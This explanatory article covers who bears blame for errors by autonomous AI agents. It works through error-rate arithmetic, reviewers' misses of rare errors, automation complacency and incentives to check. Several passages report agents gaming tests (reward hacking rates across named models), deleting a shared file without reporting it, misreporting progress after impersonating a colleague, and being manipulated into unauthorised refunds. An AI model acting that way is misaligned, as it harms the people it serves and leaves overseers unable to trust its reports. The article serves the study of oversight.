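# Accountability for errors by autonomous AI systems: error rates, oversight and the allocation of blame

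## Errors, oversight and responsibility: basic terms and arithmetic

Accountability for errors by autonomous AI systems is the question of who must answer, and who must pay, when an AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps, makes a mistake. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent makes a plan and carries it out with tools, which may let it edit files, send messages, log into accounts or move money. Older automation also acts without a person behind every step, but a programmer decided beforehand what it would do in each case, which nobody does for an agent. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, describe the change as a delegation of discretion, in which users hand over the judgement about how to do a task along with the task itself.

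An argument about blame can start from a clerk's choice to approve a bad refund, but when an AI agent approves it, the human choices were made earlier. Somebody picked the model, somebody set the spending limit, and somebody had the job of reviewing the results. What any of them could have prevented depends partly on how often the agent errs, how many of its errors a check stops, and how much the rest cost.

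### Roles and positions

The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the product around it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The configurer and the supervisor are people who work inside or alongside the deployer. The configurer sets the system's goals, permissions and limits before it runs. The supervisor watches the system, approves its actions or corrects them. One person can fill several of these roles. For example, a freelancer who buys a coding agent, sets it up and monitors it is the deployer, configurer and supervisor.

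Large organisations often split the supervisor's role among several people instead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an operator watches single outputs, a domain expert takes the borderline cases, and developers follow the system's behaviour over weeks. It distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop one bad output, from systemic oversight, which uses aggregate data and leads to retraining or redesign. The distinction matters for blame because an operator may miss an error that no reasonable person would have spotted, while whoever held the monthly figures had ample opportunity to see that such errors were accumulating.

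A person can also oversee the agent's actions in three ways. They can approve each action before it happens. They can set limits, let the agent act freely within them, and watch so they can step in when something looks wrong. Or they can review the record afterwards and repair whatever is still reversible. Approving each action gives the most control over any single action but takes the most time, and an agent that needs approval for everything loses most of its usefulness.

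Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking how they reached the answer had a log of 7,230 words to read. Checking only the answer can miss errors. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare the walking speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the group, and by luck that fly's speeds were close to the true average, so the result passed. The researchers found the error only when they went through the steps.

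### Four meanings of "responsible"

If an agent pays a $200 refund to a customer who has no right to it, several people may be responsible. A person can easily be responsible in one sense but not in another.

A loss can have several *causes*, such as the agent's action, the configurer's decision to let it pay up to $500 without approval, and the supervisor's failure to notice the error. *Deserving blame* is narrower than causing a loss, because it ordinarily requires some control over what happened, and knowledge of what was at stake or at least a fair chance of knowing. A configurer who raised the limit after two warnings meets these conditions, but a supervisor who had four seconds to review each refund may not.

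*Owing compensation* is different because a company may have to pay for a loss even if nobody in it behaved badly. Strict liability applies whether or not anyone took reasonable care, whereas negligence requires a failure of care. Finally, *having to give an account* means explaining to a customer, a board or a regulator what went wrong and what will change. The head of customer service may owe that explanation for a refund she never saw.

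Problems arise when an organisation confuses one sense of responsibility with another. It names a nearby employee as the person "in charge" of an agent, which makes that employee answerable for the agent, and after a failure the employee is blamed. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues consider giving people responsibility without the power to act on it the most critical failure of badly designed oversight. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. It looks like the reverse problem, but the two can occur together when the supervisor is blamed even though nobody deserves it.

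### The refund example

A company lets an agent issue 10,000 refunds a week. The agent gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors before they do harm, and each uncaught error costs the company $200. So there are 100 errors a week, of which 20 get through, at a cost of $4,000. In general:

expected loss = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per error

This is true by definition as long as each factor is the right average. It is useful because when one factor changes, the others change too.

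Suppose the company moves to a better model and the error rate drops to 0.4%. At the same catch rate, 8 errors would get through. But people tend to relax around a machine that is usually right, and Passi and Singh point out that this can make a highly reliable agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one. If the catch rate falls to 40%, 24 errors get through, and the better agent costs the company more than the old one did.

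| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors a week | Uncaught errors | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 100 | 20 | $4,000 |
| 0.4% | 80% | 40 | 8 | $1,600 |
| 0.4% | 50% | 40 | 20 | $4,000 |
| 0.4% | 40% | 40 | 24 | $4,800 |
| 0.2% | 0% | 20 | 20 | $4,000 |

How much better would the agent have to be for the company to stop worrying about this? Write *e* and *c* for the old error rate and catch rate, and *e′* and *c′* for the new ones. The number of refunds is the same before and after, so it cancels, and uncaught errors fall exactly when

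*e′* (1 − *c′*) < *e* (1 − *c*)

In the worst case, the reviewer stops catching any errors, so *c′* is zero and the left side is just *e′*. A lower error rate is therefore sure to reduce uncaught errors, however poor the checking becomes, only if *e′* < *e* (1 − *c*). In the example, this limit is 1% × 0.2, or 0.2%. The new agent alone must make fewer errors than the old agent and the old reviewer together let through. An agent with a 0.4% error rate does not meet this condition, so the company is better off with it only if the reviewer still catches more than half of its errors.

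The change also makes the reviewer look worse. The reviewer missed one error in five under the old model and misses three in five under the new one, while the agent's own error rate has fallen by more than half. Anyone who investigates one of those 24 refunds will find an agent with an excellent record and a reviewer who missed its error.

A check stops an error only if someone looks at the action, recognises the error and still has time to stop it, so the catch rate is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. A reviewer who reads every refund and recognises 80% of the bad ones in time has a catch rate of 80%. A reviewer who reads only one in ten catches at most 10%, even with perfect judgement. At a minute each, reading 10,000 refunds takes 167 hours, or more than four working weeks for one person. The expected-loss figure excludes the cost of this time and of good refunds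 that the reviewer wrongly blocks.

The $200 loss per error has to be the average over the errors that get through review, which may differ from the average over all errors if reviewers are better at spotting large sums. A week's losses can also be very uneven and still average $200, as with nineteen errors at $100 and one at $2,100. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 complaints about agents that users posted in public, gives some idea of how much severity varies. An automated classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents negligible and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified these reports, and people do not post about errors at random, so the percentages are not estimates for any real deployment. They do suggest that a flat loss per error is a simplification that suits refunds better than agents'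 work in general.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate an agent's safety score similarly, multiplying the probability that it breaks a constraint by the expected severity when it does. They exclude this score from their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still appear reliable. Expected loss has the same limitation, since a firm that can absorb an average loss of $4,000 a week may still be ruined by the losses of a single week.

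Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, which affects the catch rate. If it does, a reviewer can focus on the refunds the agent was unsure about and catch many more errors in the same hours. Two agents with identical error rates can therefore leave very different numbers of uncaught errors. Across 15 models, they found that gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

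### How far models differ

For at least one kind of failure, the error rate depends heavily on which model the deployer chooses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the literal instructions or the scoring method without doing the task properly. The test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, nearly eighty times Astra's.

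In one incident that the test counts, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of software components that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A deployer would call that an error. An agent that honestly misreads the date on a receipt also makes an error, but the test does not count it, so the 0.8% figure should not be used in the refund formula.

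The error rate also depends on the setting. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Vaid's (2026) experiments on six frontier models, described in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that any work that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Instructions like that come from a configurer, so a developer can fairly attribute part of an agent's error rate to the people who set it up.

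### From one action to a whole task

Gray Swan counts runs, each of which may contain many actions. The refund example counts actions. The two kinds of rate can differ enormously for the same system. If an agent gets each action wrong with probability *p*, it gets one right with probability 1 − *p*, and it gets *n* in a row right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the actions are independent of each other. The chance of at least one error in the task is what remains:

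1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent errs on 0.1% of its actions, errors are independent, and each task takes 200 actions, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one error. A seller who advertises 99.9% accuracy and a customer who complains that nearly one task in five contains an error may therefore both be right. To reduce that share to 1%, the agent would have to err only about once in 20,000 actions.

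The formula can predict failed tasks only if an error at one step does not change the chance of error at later steps and a single error is enough to spoil the result, but neither condition holds for agents.

### Errors that depend on each other

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 study from Villanova University. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. In the larger of their two collections of runs, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 74 of the 95 runs, later steps kept reusing the faulty information.

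In a simulated software company, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. This could count as two bad actions or as more than eighty, which is one reason to be wary of any error rate per action given without a rule for counting errors.

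In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Usually the agents made a new plan based on the same false premise. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar problem in single agents, which repeated their own earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores.

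Agents repair some of their errors. Wang and colleagues compared their results for 88 of the runs with human annotators' labels of the step that decided the failure. In 11 runs the human label came earlier than the fault they had identified, mostly because the labelled step was a real error that the agents fixed before a different one caused the failure. In 37 runs the human label came later than the fault, which suggests that people often place the origin of a failure too late.

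Human labelers can also misidentify the cause of a failure. In 25 runs from one collection, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labelers attributed 21 of those failures to one of the other agents.

The study has limits. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, did the tracing, and the team has not yet measured how far human readers would agree with it. All the runs took place in sandboxes, which are test environments closed off from the outside world. Because the sample included only failed runs, it provides no error rate and no evidence of how often agents repair their mistakes in runs that succeed.

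Reuse and repair make 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ inaccurate. An average error rate of 0.1% over 200 actions means 0.2 errors per task. If each early fault spoils 20 later actions on average, those errors fall in about 1% of tasks, whereas the formula gives 18%. Fewer tasks go wrong, but those that do contain many errors. If the 0.1% instead comes from short tests, where errors had no time to cause others, the rate over a long task will be higher and the formula may underestimate the share of tasks that go wrong.

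Errors can also be related across tasks, because copies of one model process all 10,000 of a deployer's refunds. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy; it started when a customer talked the agent into a refund and then posted a glowing review. An agent that misreads a clause of the refund policy will misread it every time the clause comes up. If the 100 errors in the earlier example are unrelated, between 11 and 29 will get through in most weeks. If they are all the same error, the reviewer either sees the pattern and stops every one or misses it and stops none. If the reviewer has an 80% chance of seeing it, the expected weekly loss is still $4,000, but on average the deployer loses nothing in four weeks out of five and $20,000 in the other.

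Errors can also spread between agents that can read each other's work. Vaid found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A caught error can still do harm if it stays where other agents can read it. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated themselves.

The obvious remedy is a second check by a different model, and its value depends on whether the two models fail on the same cases. If a checking model and a reviewer each catch 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, 4 of the 100 errors get through. If they miss the same errors, 20 get through, and the checking model has added nothing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same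 wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed in their errors more, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions.

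*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that figures like these depend on how independence is defined. Some questions are hard enough that even models with nothing in common will fail on them together. This is a fair point about what the models share, but for the deployer it changes the remedy more than the risk. A different checker may help if the models share a flaw, but if the cases are hard for every model, the company needs to send them to a person who can recognize the errors and has enough time to check.

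## Why people miss a larger share of rare errors

A person who checks an agent's work usually catches a smaller share of its errors as the errors become rarer. Boredom and misplaced trust can both cause this. But signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, explains why even a reviewer with constant attention and skill would often be right to let a larger share of errors through when they are rare.

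### Evidence and thresholds

A reviewer who reads a refund request notices signs of trouble, such as a date outside the return period or a story that doesn't match the order. We can treat these signs as adding up to a single score for how suspicious the refund looks. Wrong refunds score higher on average than correct ones, but the scores overlap because some correct refunds look odd and some wrong ones look ordinary. So the reviewer has to pick a threshold and stop every refund that scores above it. Stopping a wrong refund is a hit, stopping a correct one is a false alarm, and letting a wrong one through is a miss. If the reviewer reads every request in time, the hit rate is the same as the catch rate.

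Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the reviewer needs greater sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′ ("d prime"). Sensitivity is the distance between the average scores of correct and wrong refunds, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). If correct refunds score 0 on average, wrong ones score 2, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then d′ is 2.

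A wrong refund is about 7.4 times as likely as a correct one to score exactly 2, the average score for wrong refunds. If half of all refunds are wrong, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 that a refund with this score is wrong, and the reviewer should stop it. If only 1% are wrong, there are 99 correct refunds for every wrong one, so the odds are about 13 to 1 that a refund with the same score is correct, and the reviewer should approve it.

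In general, a wrong refund is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely as a correct one to score *x*. Multiply that by the odds before anyone looks, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate, and the result is the odds that this refund is wrong. A reviewer who minds both kinds of mistake equally should stop the refund when those odds are better than even, which happens when *x* is above

d′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/d′

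For 10,000 refunds and a reviewer with d′ = 2, the formula gives these results:

| Error rate | Best threshold | Catch rate | Uncaught errors | Correct refunds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 793 | 793 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 539 | 161 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 90 | 5 |
| 1%, if a miss costs 99 times a false alarm | 1.0 | 84% | 16 | 1,571 |

As the agent improves, uncaught errors rise slightly from 793 to about 850, at an error rate of 40%, and then fall to 90, even though the catch rate drops sharply. So a low catch rate doesn't show that the company is worse off with the better agent.

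Missing a larger share of rare errors doesn't show that the reviewer is careless, either. At an error rate of 1%, this reviewer misses nine errors in ten and makes 95 mistakes in all, counting both misses and false alarms. Keeping the old threshold would have caught 84 of the 100 errors but raised 1,571 false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm matter equally, the reviewer should let most of the rare errors through. But this also makes the reviewer nearly useless, since there would be only 100 mistakes with nobody checking.

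A miss and a false alarm usually don't matter equally. If a miss costs *k* times as much, the logarithm in the formula becomes ln((1 − *p*)/(*kp*)). With *p* at 1% and *k* at 99, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold returns to 1. An uncaught refund error costs $200, so this threshold is right if wrongly stopping a good refund costs about $2. The reviewer then catches 84% of the errors, but 19 out of every 20 refunds they stop are correct. A company that wants this tradeoff has to tell its reviewers that it does and accept the delays.

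The other way to catch more errors is to raise the reviewer's sensitivity (d′), for instance by showing the order history next to the request. If 1% of cases are errors and misses and false alarms count equally, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 would catch 49% of errors, and one with a d′ of 4 would catch 80%. Both would raise few false alarms.

### Experiments with rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked untrained volunteers to look for tools in cluttered, overlapping images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. False alarms became less common as the tools became rarer, as would be expected if the volunteers'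 threshold for reporting a tool had risen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the change of threshold as an important part of the effect, but not all of it.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, measured threshold and sensitivity separately. They showed 16 drivers dashcam videos lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The drivers missed 18% of hazards when half the videos contained one and 40% when only 4% did. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and their sensitivity did not change significantly, which indicates that they raised their threshold. They raised it by less than the formula recommends, because a viewer with the same sensitivity who considered misses and false alarms equally bad would have missed about half of the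 rare hazards.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists at their own job, where more is at stake than for volunteers in a short experiment. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of scans showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after the clinical part ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a single session, knowing it was a study. The 14 radiologists had missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% in the session.

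All six readers found seven of the 15 missed cancers in the later session, so those seven were visible. At least one reader found each of the other eight, which is weaker evidence that they were visible, because six readers have six chances to find each one. The two sets of readings also took place under different conditions, one during ordinary work in the clinic and the other in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have favoured the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, but the difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists may therefore have been less sensitive in the clinic as well as more reluctant to raise an alarm.

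In all these experiments the researchers varied how often any target appeared, but a particular kind of target can be far rarer. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-rays of luggage for banned items. Players' detection rate for an item rose with the logarithm of how often it appeared. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 banned items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

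The analysis covers about 200 million searches, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. But the players were not professional screeners, and they had less practice at recognising the rare items. Anyone who checks an agent's work also gets less practice at recognising its rare errors. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong may do so in fifty different ways, and its reviewer may never have seen most of them.

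### Misses that people can correct

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), object that many of these misses are errors in responding. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row get fast at it, and sometimes press the key just before they realise they have seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half of the participants could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next trial.

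Participants without the correction key missed 10% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before corrections, they had missed about as many rare targets as the group without the key. They used the key almost entirely to fix misses, so they must often have known they had just made a mistake.

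Later work suggests that this explains part of the effect, mainly in fast, repetitive tasks. When Kosovicheva and colleagues let a new group of drivers change their answers, the drivers still missed 34% of rare hazards and 18% of common ones. A forced delay before answering should help if haste is the problem, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list it among the remedies that failed to eliminate the effect. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty answers explain misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, compared with less than three seconds for their volunteers.

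A supervisor who clicks through an agent's requests may be closer to Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers than to a radiologist. If so, a short delay before each action takes effect, with a button to cancel it, would let the supervisor stop some errors noticed just after approving them, but not errors the supervisor saw and judged to be fine.

### Attempts to lower the threshold

Telling people about the problem doesn't seem to help. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned one group of drivers that people often miss rare events and told them to look out for the rare hazards. Drivers missed 57% of hazards when 1% of videos contained one, compared with 37% when 10% did, and the warning made no significant difference. Rewards work better than warnings. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal,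 although how often a target appeared still influenced them more than its reward did.

Feedback can strengthen this effect, probably because people learn from it how rare the hazards are. The drivers were told after every video whether they had been right. In a version without this feedback, they missed about the same share of rare and common hazards, 27% and 24%. People can also learn how rare targets are without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found the effect in participants who couldn't correct their responses, but those participants saw a notice before each set of trials about how common the targets would be.

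The most promising remedy is to make errors seem more common by planting some. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven methods, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare ones, though they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a T among Ls, with a T in a tenth of the displays. Adding 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones raised detection in the ordinary trials, whether the extra trials were grouped in one block or scattered throughout, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

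Planted errors mainly helped the students find similar targets. When they looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the planted trials. A company that plants wrong dates in its refund queue should therefore expect its reviewers to get better at spotting wrong dates, but perhaps not other errors.

False alarms don't always stay low either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an experiment imitating breast screening, planted targets raised detection but almost tripled the false alarm rate, to 20%, with no gain in sensitivity. The study concludes that this would cost screening programmes too much. A deployer that loses $200 on a miss and $2 on a false alarm might accept the extra false alarms to catch more errors.

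### Attention, trust and skill

A change of threshold may explain only part of a fall in the catch rate. In the earlier refund example, the catch rate halved to 40% when the agent's error rate fell from 1% to 0.4%, and uncaught errors rose. For a reviewer with d′ = 2 who treats a miss as 99 times worse than a false alarm, the same improvement in the agent raises the best threshold and lowers the catch rate from 84% to 70%, but uncaught errors fall from 16 to 12 per 10,000 refunds. For the catch rate to drop to 40%, the reviewer would also have to skip more than two refunds in five, or become worse at recognising the bad ones.

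People overlook things partly because their attention declines over a long watch. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiments of the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for up to two hours, waiting for an occasional double jump, and missed more of the jumps as time went on. Kosovicheva and colleagues note that people also do worse at such tasks when the signals are rarer. They cite work that attributes the decline over time to a rising threshold rather than to lost sensitivity, so attention and threshold may overlap in practice.

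Wolfe notes that the signals in these experiments come and go, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Someone who watches an agent work in real time can miss an error by looking away for ten seconds, but someone reviewing a queue of finished refunds can stop and pick up where they left off. Breaks and shorter shifts should therefore help the person watching in real time more.

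Automation complacency can affect even a rested reviewer who has just started work, because it comes from experience with a machine that has usually been right. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people several flight-simulator tasks to do by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges for faults. People whose system had been consistently reliable missed more of its failures than people whose system had varied in reliability. The problem did not appear when watching the gauges was the only task, which suggests that people had moved their attention to work that seemed to need it more. Reviewers may also deliberately skip checks because checking takes effort, but they can become complacent without deciding to.

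Doing the task themselves for a while might cure people's complacency, but a break won't, because the machine will be just as reliable when they return. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, and cites a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy on reallocating tasks between people and automation.

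Loss of skill takes longer and lowers sensitivity itself. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of automation", a 1983 paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the machine does it properly. The operator must also take over when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than routine operation. But automation has removed the routine work through which operators used to build and keep that skill.

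In the refund example, suppose a reviewer stops handling refunds by hand and their d′ falls from 2 to 1. At an error rate of 1%, with misses still 99 times as costly, a reviewer using the best threshold would catch 69% of errors instead of 84% and stop about 3,050 correct refunds instead of 1,570. Rest or a stern reminder would not restore the reviewer's earlier performance.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

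Mitchell and colleagues argue that all this applies especially to AI agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that prolonged use of agents weakens the attention, judgement and expertise a person needs to supervise them. They add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents that are better at sounding confident, which would make supervision even harder.

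Much of their support comes from settings without agents. Bainbridge wrote about industrial control, and a 2013 study they cite examined boredom in people supervising several unmanned vehicles. Two other sources deal with students and chatbots, and with brain activity in people who wrote essays with an AI's help. The study of skill loss that comes closest to their claim followed doctors performing colonoscopies. After the doctors got used to AI that pointed out possible growths, they found fewer when working without it. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed. The doctors were also doing the procedure themselves with an AI assistant, not approving a machine's work.

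The evidence about agents themselves is thinner, and nearly all of it comes from programming. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers. Some of them relied on shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Passi is also an author of the position paper. The rest of the evidence includes a workshop paper on how closely software engineers engage with coding agents, an Anthropic post about users who stop reading what they approve, a programmer's blog post and an anonymous Reddit comment.

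These accounts make it plausible that people supervise agents badly, but they don't show that supervising makes people worse at it. A developer who trusts the tests may still be able to find the bug when asked to look. In that case the problem is complacency or a sensible saving of time, and a change in working habits could fix it quickly. If developers have lost that ability, the employer needs to retrain them or have them do some of the work by hand. Telling these apart would require measuring the same people's ability before and after a long period of supervision, and none of the agent studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe does this. The training loop is also a prediction, and their diagram labels it "potential".

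Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way, which is harder to follow. This difference is a good reason to expect people to supervise agents poorly from the start, but it is not evidence that their supervision gets worse with practice.

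They suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and treating the ones a reviewer misses as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software projects fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. A deployer could help settle the question by planting errors of equal difficulty every few months and comparing reviewers who only approve the agent's work with colleagues who still do some of it themselves. The planted errors would have to be few, because Becker and colleagues found that planting many makes people better at finding that kind of error, which could hide the decline the deployer was trying to measure.

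## What makes a supervisor check

Reviewers miss many errors because of perception and habit, but they may also decide not to look. Checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. Economists assume that a person decides whether to check by weighing the loss they expect a check to prevent against the effort it takes.

### The checking condition

A supervisor who weighs costs and benefits this way will check an action when

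error rate × catch rate if checked × loss per error × supervisor's share of the loss > cost of the check

The company's own condition is the same, except that its share is usually close to the whole loss.

Suppose that checking a refund takes a minute, costs $0.50 and catches 80% of errors, and that each uncaught error still costs $200. At an error rate of 1%, a check saves the company an average of 1% × 80% × $200, or $1.60, so it should want every refund checked. At 0.2%, a check saves only $0.32, so the company would be spending $5,000 a week to prevent $3,200 of losses and should drop the check.

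Now suppose the reviewer bears a tenth of the loss, perhaps through a smaller bonus, and also bears the $0.50 cost of checking because their pay depends on how many refunds they clear. At an error rate of 1%, the check is worth only $0.16 to them, so they skip a check the company wants.

| Error rate | Value of a check to the company | Value to a reviewer who bears a tenth | Share the reviewer must bear to check |
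|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.60 | $0.16 | 31% |
| 0.4% | $0.64 | $0.06 | 78% |
| 0.2% | $0.32 | $0.03 | 156% |

At an error rate of 0.2%, even a reviewer who personally paid for every error would skip the check, and the company would have no reason to complain. The company may still want checks on large refunds. If that rate holds for refunds of every size, and a wrong refund costs its full amount, a check pays for itself on refunds above $312.50.

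*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a more general model. A worker first decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and then how much effort to put into verifying the result. A worker who finds an error also has to redo the task, which reduces the benefit of finding it. If correcting a bad refund takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, worth $5, a reviewer who bears $20 of the loss gains only $15 by catching it.

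In this model, a tiny difference in skill can produce a large difference in behaviour. A reviewer who bears 40% of the refund loss should check only if they would catch more than 62.5% of the errors, so someone who would catch 63% checks everything and a colleague who would catch 62% checks nothing. Their manager sees catch rates of 63% and zero and may conclude that the second reviewer is lazy, although both made the same calculation. Huang and colleagues show that an institution can therefore get worse work from some people after giving them AI, even if those people are unbiased and are themselves better off.

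### Paying for accuracy

The company could try to close the gap by paying reviewers for results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that this gets more expensive as AI improves, an effect they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company may respond by delaying a better system, relying on the AI alone, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

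Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a broader result that covers any scheme that pays people only according to whether the final outputs are correct. With a simple reward per correct output, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes of this kind can slow this growth but can't stop it.

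Suppose the company pays the reviewer a reward for every refund that turns out to be right. Checking raises the chance that a refund is right from 99% to 99.8%. For this improvement to be worth $0.50 to the reviewer, the reward has to be $62.50. The company would pay it on nearly all 10,000 refunds, spending about $624,000 a week to prevent $16,000 of losses. Random spot checks of ordinary refunds don't solve the problem, because most of those refunds are right whether or not anyone checked them.

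The result assumes that a reviewer's pay can't fall below zero. A company that could charge reviewers $62.50 for each error they miss, and raise their basic pay to compensate, would avoid most of the expense. But at an error rate of 0.2%, the charge would have to be $312.50, which few reviewers would accept.

The result also leaves out payments for catching errors. A bounty of $62.50 for each real error the reviewer stops would cost the company $5,000 a week. As errors became rarer, the company could keep the total the same by paying a larger bounty less often, but the reviewer's income would become very uneven. With one error in 100,000 refunds, the bounty would have to be $62,500, and the reviewer would earn it about once every three months.

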